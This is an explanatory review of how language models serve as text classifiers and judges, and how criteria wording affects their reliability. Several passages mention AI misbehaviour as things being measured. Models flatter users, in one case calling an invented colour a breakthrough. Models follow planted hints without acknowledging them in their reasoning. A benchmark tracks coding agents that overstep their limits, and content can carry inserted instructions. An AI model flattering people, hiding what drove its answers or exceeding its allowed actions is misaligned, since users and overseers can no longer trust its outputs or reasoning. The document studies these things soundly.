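# Specifying decision criteria to make language model classifiers reliable

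## Language model classifiers and how their reliability is measured

A classifier sorts items into categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email as spam or not spam. Engineers have long built text classifiers by training them on examples labelled by hand. Users can skip this training with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give the model a text, ask a question about it in ordinary language and take the answer as the label. From here on, "classifier" means a language model used in this way, and "judge" means a classifier that assesses another model's output.

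According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a conventional safety classifier never receives the policy behind its labels. It infers a boundary from thousands of labelled examples, so a new policy requires new training. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy as an input alongside the content, and a developer can rewrite it at any time. OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good samples can still perform better than these models. The results also depend heavily on how the user writes the policy.

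### What goes in and what comes out

The input has up to five parts: the text, a question about it, a criterion (a written statement of what qualifies a text for the label), the allowed answers and sometimes a few worked examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a fuller version, with definitions of key terms, separate descriptions of what does and does not violate the policy, and four to six short labelled examples. A program joins the parts into one string. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this string q and writes the probability that the model gives to each possible label y as P(y | q). The user may ask for a 0 or 1 alone, for the number of the rule that the text broke, or for a short rationale as well.

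A user does not have to fill in all the parts. For example, a researcher who studies chatbots might ask a model "Does this reply show intellectual humility?" about each of a thousand replies and allow the answers yes and no. This question will serve as the running example. The prompt's only criterion is the name of a property. It doesn't specify whether one "I could be wrong" at the end of a confident reply is enough, or whether a reply counts if it hedges everything, including things that are certain, so the boundary has to come from the model.

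A model's answer depends on its whole input, including the wording of the prompt, so the measuring instrument is the model and its prompt together. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test using two prompts that differed in style but not in meaning. Two model judges each compared pairs of responses to ten questions, 20 times under each prompt. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, changing the prompt changed which response won more often.

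### Where people use them

Much of the literature is about grading model outputs. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), for example, the judge reads a source, an output based on it and a checklist, then answers yes or no to each item on the checklist. By default, the output passes only if every answer is yes.

Developers also use judges to estimate how common some behaviour is in a model's replies, such as a safety violation or a needless refusal. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual routine, which is to run the model on a fixed set of prompts and have a judge assess the replies. Developers use these estimates to help decide which model to release.

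When online platforms use the same technique, putting their moderation rules directly into the instruction, it is called "policy-as-prompt". *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges that the method is appealing because a platform can change its moderation by editing a sentence, but argues that it is too unstable to use alone. Users can insert their own instructions into the content, and the platform's rules have to be compatible with whatever is in earlier layers of the prompt.

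Social scientists also use language models to code texts, which means assigning newspaper articles or speeches to the categories of a codebook. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) treats the models as measurement tools for political science and tests them on codebooks with as many as 142 categories. Errors in the labels can cause errors in the findings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) replicated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies and found that the best models of the time led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. These errors included finding effects that did not exist and reversing the sign of real ones.

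### Two error rates and a base rate

Suppose that 50 of the hypothetical researcher's 1,000 replies actually show intellectual humility. The base rate, the share of all texts that have the property, is 5%. The classifier correctly labels 48 of the 50 humble replies as humble, a true positive rate of 96%, and 760 of the other 950 as not humble, a true negative rate of 80%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the medical names for these two rates, sensitivity and specificity, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

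Most of the replies labelled humble are not humble, even though both rates sound respectable. The classifier wrongly labels 20% of the 950 other replies, or 190, as humble. Together with the 48 humble replies it finds, that makes 238 replies labelled humble. Precision, the share of positive labels that are correct, is therefore 20%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 80.8% despite these errors. A classifier that labelled nothing humble would have 95% accuracy without finding a single humble reply. Instead of accuracy, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* reports, for every rubric, the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail.

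The count suffers too. The researcher would report humility in 23.8% of replies when the truth is 5%. Write H for the true positive rate, F for the false positive rate (one minus the true negative rate) and θ for the base rate. The expected share of yes answers is

Hθ + F(1 − θ) = 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.238.

Lee and colleagues show that the classifier overestimates the true prevalence θ whenever θ is below F / (F + 1 − H), which is 83% for these rates, and underestimates it above that. Anyone who knows H and F can work backwards from the measured prevalence to the true one. The classifier also shrinks differences between models. Collot and colleagues show that a real difference in prevalence is multiplied by H − F, here 0.76, so a gap of ten percentage points would look like 7.6.

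The better of two judges can therefore depend on the task. Collot and colleagues give a real example with 1,000 labelled items, of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge had a true positive rate of 76% and a true negative rate of 85%, while the second had rates of 57% and 92%. The second had higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and precision (0.41 against 0.32). Collot and colleagues prefer the first because its H − F is larger (0.61 against 0.49) and it preserves more of any difference between models. That is a sound argument when the task is comparing models, but a moderator who removes every flagged post might reasonably choose the second, although more than half of the removals would still be mistakes.

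### Agreement corrected for chance

Researchers often have a set of human ratings rather than a settled truth, and report how well the classifier agrees with them. Two raters who assigned labels at random would still agree some of the time, and Cohen's kappa is meant to allow for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the humility example, pₒ is 0.808. The classifier answers yes 23.8% of the time and the correct answer is yes 5% of the time, so pₑ is 0.05 × 0.238 + 0.95 × 0.762, or about 0.74. Kappa is therefore 0.27, which would count as weak on conventional scales.

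Kappa can fall far below raw agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites one study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of expert preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and found that kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with 84.9% agreement. Chance agreement probably explains only part of that gap, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70 if two labels were used equally often. The raw agreement figure also excludes pairs that the human experts called a tie.

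Researchers disagree about whether kappa suits rare properties. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), in which judges rated replies to users with signs of psychosis, uses kappa on the grounds that it handles unbalanced classes well. The three judges had kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 against a human consensus, and kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Collot and colleagues argue instead that when one class is rare, kappa can fall towards zero even for a good classifier. For example, in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, some violations were so rare that chance agreement (pₑ) was close to 1. A few disagreements then pushed kappa to zero or below, even though raw agreement stayed high.

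The humility classifier's results support Collot's position. If half the replies in the set were humble and both the classifier's rates stayed the same, its kappa would rise from 0.27 to 0.76. Kappa does help identify a classifier that always answers no, since that classifier scores zero. But kappa measured on one set of texts is a poor guide to kappa on a set with a different base rate, so the two rates should be reported with it.

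### Consistent and wrong

Reliability concerns whether repeated or equivalent judgements agree, while validity concerns whether they track the property the user meant. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is consistent but can't measure the temperature.

Language model judges can be highly consistent and still repeat a bias. Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons several times and swapped the order of the two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet the share of wins for the answer in the first position differed from the neutral 50% by 19 and 12.5 points respectively.

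Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, measuring separately how often they kept a verdict when they should and how often they changed it when they should. Some edits left the correct verdict alone, such as a change of register, and others altered it, such as extending a claim from one river basin to all of them. Human annotators decided which way each edit in the second group should move the verdict. With the judges set to be about equally stable, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The result covers a single property, but in general, stability under harmless edits does not guarantee that a judge will respond to edits that matter.

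Agreement among several judges does not show that a measurement is valid, because they may all be answering the wrong question. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdrew a finding because of this problem. He had concluded that AI agents pick up false beliefs when they read each other's messages, since the rate of "hallucinations" rose from 0.289 to 0.554. But the judge had been told to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that wrote, in effect, "my colleague's record names the wrong city" was flagged for pointing out the error. When three judges from three companies separated what an agent asserted from what it reported, the increase disappeared (the change was −0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Under the old scoring method, the same three judges reproduced most of the increase. Human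 labels have not yet confirmed the new count, so the correction is provisional, but the original question was clearly flawed.

Statistics that need no correct labels cannot detect this kind of failure. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge to check short science answers against lists of ten points. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for the error-free answer key, so it did not reveal the judge's mistakes. Comparison with the key showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

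### Discrimination and threshold

Errors as lopsided as those raise a further question: did the judge fail to see the difference between present and absent points, or did it see the difference and accept too readily? Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give the standard formulas, with z for the inverse of the normal distribution function:

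d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, d′, measures how well the classifier separates texts with the property from texts without it. The threshold, c, measures how much evidence a yes requires. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means the classifier leans towards yes. For the humility classifier, z(0.96) is 1.75 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 2.59 and c is about −0.45. It separates the two kinds of reply quite well but says yes too easily. Using these measures doesn't require believing that a language model weighs evidence as a person does. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses the theory purely to break performance into its components.

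A new wording can change c, d′ or both. Adding "answer yes only when you are certain" tells the model nothing new about humility, so it will probably raise c. A definition that names the relevant features may raise d′ because it tells the model what to look for, while one that names the wrong features, such as polite phrasing, may lower d′. Many rewrites will change both quantities, although in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments on refusals, prompts mostly moved the threshold. The constructed figures below show how each change would affect the 1,000 replies.

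| Effect of the new wording | H | F | d′ | c | Humble replies found | False finds | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the broad question) | 96% | 20% | 2.59 | −0.45 | 48 | 190 | 20% |
| Higher threshold only | 79% | 3.6% | 2.59 | 0.50 | 39 | 34 | 53% |
| Better discrimination only | 98.6% | 9.7% | 3.50 | −0.45 | 49 | 93 | 35% |
| Both | 96% | 4% | 3.50 | 0.00 | 48 | 38 | 56% |

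The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse in practice. Both show a sharp drop in yes answers, from 238 to 73 and 86 respectively, and precision of a little over one half. But the higher threshold alone (second row) misses 11 of the 50 humble replies, while the wording that also improves discrimination (fourth row) misses only two. To tell which has happened when the yes count falls, a researcher needs a set of humble and other replies with known correct labels.

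## Broad and narrow criteria

The classifier in the humility example wrongly labels 190 replies as humble. An obvious remedy is to tell it more about what counts as humble. Adding a required feature to a definition can reduce the number of things that fit it, but never increase it. For example, "vehicle" covers bicycles, lorries and locomotives, "vehicle with an engine" excludes the bicycles, and "vehicle with an engine that runs on rails" excludes the lorries too.

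In 1970 the political scientist Giovanni Sartori described this trade-off as a ladder of abstraction. Researchers climb the ladder by dropping defining features, so that a concept covers more cases but carries less information about each one, and they come down by adding features. Sartori criticized colleagues for what he called conceptual stretching, which meant applying familiar terms to more and more countries without deciding which features to drop, so that the terms became vague.

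If A is the set of texts with one feature and B is the set with another, the texts with both, A ∩ B, can never outnumber those in A. If every text in A has the second feature, requiring it excludes nothing. But a longer definition isn't always narrower. "Shows humility, for instance by admitting doubt, crediting others or asking for correction" is longer than "shows humility", but it adds examples rather than requirements and may well let more texts in.

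A broad criterion, such as the original humility question, names a property without saying where its boundary lies, so different models, or the same model under different prompts, may draw the boundary in different places. A narrow criterion lists features that a reader could look for in the text.

### The humility question, rewritten

The researcher could replace "Does this reply show intellectual humility?" with a narrow instruction to answer yes only if the reply commits to a claim, names a specific way the claim could be wrong, and says what the reader should check because of it. The table applies both versions to six invented replies to a gardener who asks why a tomato plant's leaves are turning yellow. The second column is a guess at how a lenient classifier would answer.

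| Reply | Broad question | Narrow criterion | Humble, in the researcher's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It needs nitrogen. I could be wrong, of course." | Yes | No | No |
| "It might be water, light, nitrogen or disease. Every garden is different." | Yes | No | No |
| "It probably needs nitrogen. Overwatering looks similar, so feel the soil before you feed it." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I can't tell from this description, and a guess might lead you to treat the wrong problem." | Yes | No | Yes |
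| "You're right, I misread your photo. The new leaves are yellow, so it needs iron, not nitrogen." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "It is certainly nitrogen. I could only be wrong if you described it badly, so check what you wrote." | No | Yes | No |

The narrow criterion excludes the token disclaimer and the reply that hedges everything, as the researcher wanted. It also excludes two replies that are humble in other ways. One is an admission of not knowing, so it doesn't commit to a claim. The other retracts a mistake but gives no way the new diagnosis could be wrong.

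The last reply is arrogant but still qualifies, because the rewrite replaces the word "humble" with three features, and a text can have all three without being humble. The rewrite is therefore not strictly a step down Sartori's ladder. "Intellectually humble, and also commits to a claim, names a flaw and gives a check" would be a step down, since every qualifying text would still have to be humble. Keeping the word would probably exclude the last reply, but the researcher would again be relying on the classifier's own idea of humility.

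A narrow criterion can raise precision but miss many true cases, as an invented example shows. Suppose that of the 50 humble replies in the set of 1,000, 31 give a claim, a flaw and a check, 12 admit that they don't know, and 7 withdraw a mistake. A classifier that applied the narrow criterion perfectly would find 31 of the 50, a true positive rate of 62%. If 10 of the other 950 replies also fit the criterion's wording, the classifier would give 41 yes answers, and precision would be 76%, up from 20% with the broad question. The researcher would report humility in 4.1% of replies, which is much closer to the true 5% than the broad question's 23.8%, but partly because the 10 false positives happen to offset some of the 19 missed replies.

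These figures depend on the classifier following the criterion, which the next section covers, and on it interpreting the criterion as the researcher does. The narrow version leaves less to interpret, but the classifier must still decide what counts as "specific", such as whether "soil conditions vary" is a specific way to be wrong.

### What happens when the boundary is left open

Researchers in business strategy use language models to rate company plans, often on loosely defined qualities such as humility. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had a model compare the same two business descriptions from an investor's viewpoint. They asked which business was more likely to succeed, which was the better idea or which was better written, and ran each wording 20 times. Results for "more likely to succeed" and "better idea" differed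 by only 0.3 percentage points, while "better written" differed from both by 12 to 13 points.

The three wordings name different properties, and a well-written plan can be a poor idea, so a model that understood all three might also give different answers. The shift therefore doesn't establish that the model replaces a vague quality with whatever the prompt suggests, which is how Camuffo and colleagues interpret it. The shift is also no larger than some that had nothing to do with meaning. When Camuffo and colleagues rearranged the clauses of the question about success without changing its meaning, the answers moved 8 to 28 points away from those for other phrasings.

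Their experiment with roles is better evidence of an open boundary. They kept the same question (which business is more likely to succeed?) but told the model to answer from the viewpoint of an investor, a founder or an environmental activist. The activist's answers differed from the investor's by 69 points and from the founder's by 85. An activist and a founder may well mean different things by success, such as lower emissions and survival, and the prompt did not specify which meaning to use. A question about profit after five years would leave less room for the role to affect the answer, but the experiment did not include one. The share of runs that chose the first business also varied by model, from 15% to 100% across six models released in 2024 and 2025. These results come from a single pair of descriptions, so the sizes of the shifts may not carry over to other texts.

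Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, studied whether stored notes about a user's beliefs increase sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Three models judged the replies using identical prompts. In one condition, with the notes removed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled 6.67% of the replies from a small model called Phi-3.5 Mini as sycophantic, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 35.30% of the same replies that way.

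After reading some of the replies, Sharma and colleagues suspected that the judges treated hedging differently. One judge might pass any reply that doesn't endorse the user's false belief, while another might count a failure to correct the belief as partial agreement. Both are reasonable readings of "sycophantic", and a sentence in the prompt could specify which to use. But they did not determine which labels were right in the disputed cases, and some of GPT-4o-mini's labels were mistakes. On factual questions, it labelled 11.6% of replies as both correct and endorsing the misconception. One of these replies explained that camels' humps store fat and called the idea that they store water a misconception. Such contradictory labels made up 16% of its sycophantic labels on those questions. A clearer definition of hedging would not obviously fix these errors.

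A much larger comparison concerns reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working faithful if it reveals what actually led to the answer. To test for faithfulness, they can add a hint that points to a wrong answer and see whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which one of 12 models had switched to the hinted answer, then ran three classifiers on all of them:

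- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", counted 74.4% of the cases as faithful.
- A pipeline used the same patterns and sent whatever they missed to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

Young explains the gap as the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. If depending on a hint meant mentioning it and meeting some further condition, the pipeline should have accepted every case that Sonnet accepted, as Sartori's ladder implies. This was almost true for sycophancy hints, which invite the model to defer to someone's opinion. Of 2,034 cases, the pipeline alone accepted 883 and Sonnet alone accepted 2. But for hints placed in a question's metadata, Sonnet alone accepted 297 cases and the pipeline alone accepted 151.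 Sonnet was therefore not just applying a stricter version of the pipeline's criterion. Either the pipeline missed real acknowledgements or Sonnet accepted reasoning that contained none.

Classifiers can also produce similar totals while disagreeing on many individual cases. For hints about how a grader would mark the question, the pipeline counted 80.6% of cases as faithful and Sonnet counted 77.7%. They disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 cases (19%), but the totals were close because the disagreements ran in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

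The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Comparing faithfulness figures from studies that used different classifiers would therefore be unwise. We can't tell from Young's design how much of the disagreement comes from the criterion, because the type of classifier changed too. A list of patterns, a panel of models and a single larger model would probably disagree somewhat even if they all used the same criterion. To separate the two effects, a study would need to give one model both definitions and give each definition to several models.

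### Where concrete criteria helped

If judges disagree because each interprets a vague criterion differently, more concrete criteria should increase their agreement. The largest improvement of this kind comes from *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions. Because the questions are unsolved, judges have no answer key. At first, they scored each answer on a few abstract dimensions, using a continuous scale. The rank correlation between judges was 0.35, where 1 means they put the answers in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

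Jeong then had a model write a checklist of five to eight criteria for each question and fixed the checklist before any grading. One question is whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. An answer must mention the protein AQP4 as a target, acknowledge that no such treatment has entered trials for Alzheimer's, and avoid claiming that one works. The judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and the score is a weighted average. Jeong's rule for writing the criteria excludes "Discusses the mechanism well" but allows "Identifies AQP4 depolarization as a candidate mechanism". With the checklists, the correlation between judges rose to 0.82.

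Some of that rise may have causes other than concreteness. The checklists also gave every judge the same list of things to look for and replaced a continuous scale with three levels. Jeong attributes the rise to the shared, fixed list. Testing a fixed list of vague criteria would show how much agreement comes from sharing a list and how much from the criteria on it.

The correlation is also between language models, not between models and medical experts, so it is evidence of reliability only. The model that wrote the checklists had access to reference answers. Jeong found that about 74% of the citations in those answers pointed to papers that did not support the claim, and refused to grade against the answers for that reason. If a checklist included one of their errors, both judges would grade against that error and agree with each other.

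The same benchmark shows how a loosely defined criterion can affect a result. Jeong also measured how often the papers that models cite fail to support the claims attached to them. The rate was 15.9% with one judge and 10.6% with another. Both figures leave out citations that only partly support the claim. When Jeong had a sample of 25 partial cases judged again under a strict yes-or-no rule, 10 became failures, which would raise the overall rate to as much as about 25%. The definition of support therefore matters more here than the choice between the two judges.

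In *Autorubric*, which presents a software framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to grade reports from three research agents. AI researchers wrote the 931 criteria, all answered yes or no. The two judges disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts overall, 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis, and 14 to 15% for criteria about enumeration and depth. One would expect this difference if a criterion like "lists the main methods" leaves less to interpretation than one like "critically assesses the methods".

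Still, the difference is only suggestive. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, and one criterion could fall into several groups. Critical analysis may also be harder to recognise, even when it is well defined. And the rates are not corrected for chance agreement, which would be high if nearly every report passed the enumeration criteria.

Rao and Callison-Burch also compared a judge with human graders on answers to a university chemistry exam. For one question, Gemini 3 Flash checked 32 students' answers against eight criteria. It agreed with the graders on 31 of the 32 answers about whether the student said that an electron in an inner shell feels a higher core charge, but on only 5 about whether the student "partially explains" the link between potential energy and ionization energy. The judge tended to give credit where the graders had not.

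An unstated boundary may be responsible. The rubric had a separate criterion, worth twice as many points, for explaining the link fully, so the graders probably gave a student points for only one of them. The judge considered each criterion in a separate request, so it could easily have decided that a student who explained the link fully had also explained it partially. If so, changing the wording to "partially but not fully" might fix much of the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test this change.

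Concrete wording does not guarantee agreement, however. Another criterion on the exam, which seems specific, was whether the student said that whole-number ratios mean matter comes in indivisible units. The judge matched the graders on only 17 of 29 answers, with a kappa of 0.03.

### What a narrow criterion can miss

Young's list of text patterns is about as precise as a criterion can be. It gives the same result every time on the same text, and anyone can see why. But it appears to overcount faithful cases for some hints and undercount them for others. For sycophancy hints, the patterns counted 96.8% of cases as faithful, while Sonnet counted 53.9%. Finding the words "the professor suggested" in a model's reasoning doesn't show that the suggestion made any difference. For metadata hints, the patterns counted 59.8% and Sonnet 69.9%, perhaps because models acknowledged the hint in words that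 were not on the list. The rate for one model, Nemotron-Nano-9B, rose from 37.5% to 67.4% once the panel of language models looked at the cases that the patterns had missed. Across all hints, the patterns and Sonnet were less than five percentage points apart, so a researcher who looked only at the totals might have concluded that the patterns were good enough.

A clear criterion can also measure a different property from the one intended. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a judge score 8,830 replies from Google's Gemini models on several scales from 1 to 5, including one for sycophancy and one for refusal. The prompts pressed the model to agree, flatter or help with something unethical. Each reply also received a pass or fail. Among the 1,760 replies with moderate sycophancy scores (from 3 to just under 4), 93.69% passed.

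The verdict came from the refusal scale, although it looks like the result of a sycophancy test with a lenient pass mark. A reply passed if at least two of the judge's three votes gave it a refusal score of 3 or lower, meaning that it had declined the request or offered an alternative. Moving the pass mark would not have made the verdict track sycophancy much better. The verdict accounts for 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores, and Keough calculates that no other rule based on the refusal score could account for more than 35%.

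A refusal test can work well for unethical requests and still miss most flattery. One user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked the model to call it a breakthrough. The model did, and also called the user a visionary. The judge gave this reply the highest possible score for sycophancy, but the reply passed the refusal test because inventing a colour is harmless. Keough had four judges explain their scores on a sample of replies, and at least 26% of the explanations mentioned that the user had not asked for anything harmful. The share was 52% for prompts that sought approval of a lifestyle choice and 0.2% for prompts that proposed something unethical.

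The exact figure of 93.69% deserves some caution because the sycophancy scores are imprecise. On moderately sycophantic replies, the highest and lowest of the four judges' scores were 1.66 points apart on average, compared with 0.14 for clean replies. Keough's human raters were also a small group that included the author and members of the author's family. However, the mismatch between refusal and flattery follows from how the verdict was constructed, so it doesn't depend on those scores.

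The humility criterion has a milder form of this problem, and the researcher can deal with it in two ways. One is to widen the criterion by adding specific alternatives. A reply could also qualify if the model says it doesn't know and explains what information is missing, or if it withdraws a specific earlier claim. In the invented set, the first alternative could recover up to 12 of the lost replies and the second all 7. A reader can still look for each of these in the text, so a criterion can be both wide and precise. But each addition also gives unsuitable replies another way to qualify, and the arrogant reply about nitrogen would still qualify.

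The other way is to keep the narrow criterion and rename the result. The criterion supports the statement "4.1% of replies give the reader a specific way to check a claim." For someone who wants chatbots to be easier to check, this figure may be more useful than one for humility.

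## Whether models follow the definition they are given

A narrow criterion helps only if the classifier applies it. A prompt can convey a label's meaning through its name, a written definition and worked examples. In the humility example, the name is "intellectual humility", the narrow definition requires a claim, a specific flaw and a check, and the researcher might add a few labelled replies. For most texts, all three lead to the same answer, so a correct label doesn't show which one the classifier used. But given a reply like "It needs nitrogen. I could be wrong, of course.", a classifier that goes by the name may well answer yes, although the definition excludes the reply.

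### Background and systematized concepts

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier distinguished between a background concept, the loose set of meanings people attach to a term, and a systematized concept, the precise version a researcher adopts for a study. Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith applied the distinction to language models in *Codebook LLMs*, a 2024 preprint later published in a 2026 issue of *Political Analysis*. Their example is "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, but CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, does not count gatherings in support of a person or policy as protests. A model that relied on its own idea of a protest would give a rally for a candidate the same label in both projects and be wrong in one.

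*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) separates two sources of wrong labels. Conceptualization errors come from incomplete definitions, and operationalization errors come from applying definitions incorrectly. If a codebook leaves out whether supportive rallies count as protests, even an expert who follows it perfectly can produce wrong labels, and a more accurate model won't remove the bias. The experiments below mostly concern operationalization errors, where the definition is in the prompt but the model may not apply it.

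### Separating the name from the definition

Halterman and Keith collected three codebooks on protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and policy positions in party manifestos. They ran several tests on the Pakistani codebook with two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B.

One test replaced each label's name with a neutral identifier such as LABEL_1 but kept the definitions. A model that works from the definitions should do about as well as before. Another test shuffled the names so that each appeared with a different definition. For example, if the definition of an assassination appears under the name RIOT, a model that follows the codebook should label an assassination RIOT. Both models did worse on both tests than with the original names.

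A third test added an arbitrary exception to the codebook, saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. Halterman and Keith also added a sentence about elephants to the documents. They tested each document with and without the exception and with and without the elephant sentence. A document should lose its label only when both are present. The models did poorly on this test too.

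Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook to see what each contributed. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, averaged over the categories. Mistral-7B scored 0.53 with the full codebook and lower when parts were removed. But in one comparison, a prompt with only the label names did better than one that also had the definitions. Some of Mistral-7B's individual answers also conflicted with the definitions. For example, the manifesto codebook's category for supporting welfare "excludes education", yet the model suggested that category for a sentence in favour of education funding.

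*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its codebook sorts political events by what one actor does to another, and familiar words don't reliably indicate the correct label. For example, an activist's hunger strike is labeled THREATEN when he announces it, PROTEST when he stages it, and YIELD when he ends it after negotiations.

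Definitions helped with these distinctions. Average F1 rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 when the codebook also included examples and rules for commonly confused categories. The definitions were still useful when neutral identifiers replaced the label names. F1 was then 0.566 with the short definitions and 0.519 with the richer codebook, compared with accuracy of about 0.61 to 0.62 on the same texts with the usual names.

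Shuffled names had a much larger effect. F1 fell to between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on the prompting method, and the richer codebook did no better than the short definitions. Some of this drop may have occurred because He and colleagues left some of the original names in the instructions and definitions, which gave the models contradictory guidance. Still, the contrast suggests these models can use a definition when the name is uninformative, but have much more trouble when the name belongs to a different definition.

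### Reassigned definitions and fine-tuning

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed audit so far, in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* They used Halterman and Keith's three codebooks, with the manifesto categories reduced to 49, and moved every definition to a different label. For example, if the definition of a rally now appears under MARCH, then for a news report about a rally, MARCH matches the supplied definition, RALLY matches the original meaning, and any other label matches neither. They tested ten such rearrangements, with 1,000 documents per codebook. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, and its last column shows how often randomly chosen labels would match the supplied definition.

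| Codebook | Follows supplied definition | Keeps original label | Other label | Invalid answer | Random match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 labels) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos (49 labels) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

Mistral-7B followed the supplied definitions about as often as random choice would. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did somewhat better in a smaller test with 200 documents per codebook and one rearrangement. It followed the definition for 24.5% of documents in both the protest and violence sets, but for none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original label about half the time in all three sets.

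The reassigned definitions seem to have disrupted many answers without determining them. With only the label names for the Pakistani data, Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.44. If the definitions had no influence, its agreement with the original labels should have stayed near that level, but it fell to 21% with the reassigned definitions. This comparison is rough because F1 and agreement are different measures.

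The test is also artificial. A human coder might suspect a misprint if the codebook defined a march as a rally, but neither He and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues tried the rearranged codebooks on people. Researchers who revise a codebook usually move a category's boundary rather than swap its name with another's, so a model could fail the test and still handle an ordinary revision well.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on labelled examples, is a common remedy for poor performance. When Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the Pakistani data, its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82. Mishra and colleagues found that such gains need not mean a model has learned to follow the codebook. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three datasets and repeated the audit. Performance under the original codebook improved in all six cases. Under the reassigned codebooks,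 the models kept the original label more often than before fine-tuning in all six, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They followed the supplied definition less often in both protest cases, and reliably more often in only one case, by 2 points.

Human coders labelled all the training texts under the original codebook. A model can match those labels by learning which texts go with which category names, and nothing in the data rewards it for checking the definition. The fine-tuned model may work well while the definition stays the same, but if the researcher later narrows the definition, the model may go on applying the old one.

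### Examples against definitions

Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without training. For each new document, Mishra and colleagues retrieved the most similar texts from the training data and put them in the prompt with their labels. For Mistral-7B on the Pakistani data, this raised F1 from 0.548 with the codebook alone to 0.774. They then removed the language model and gave each document the most common label among its retrieved examples. This achieved 93% of the same improvement, so the labels of similar texts were enough to produce most of the gain.

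To see what happens when examples and definitions disagree, Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in the examples, such as PROTEST and RALLY, without changing the texts. Among documents that Llama-3.3-70B had previously given one of the two labels, they counted how many switched to the other. With only the relabelled examples in the prompt, 71% switched for manifestos, 69% for protests and 89% for violence. Adding the original codebook reduced these shares to 9%, 20% and 79%. The codebook therefore overrode the examples almost completely for manifestos but hardly at all for violence. It's unclear how much of this reduction came from the definitions, because adding the codebook also gave the model the full list of label names.

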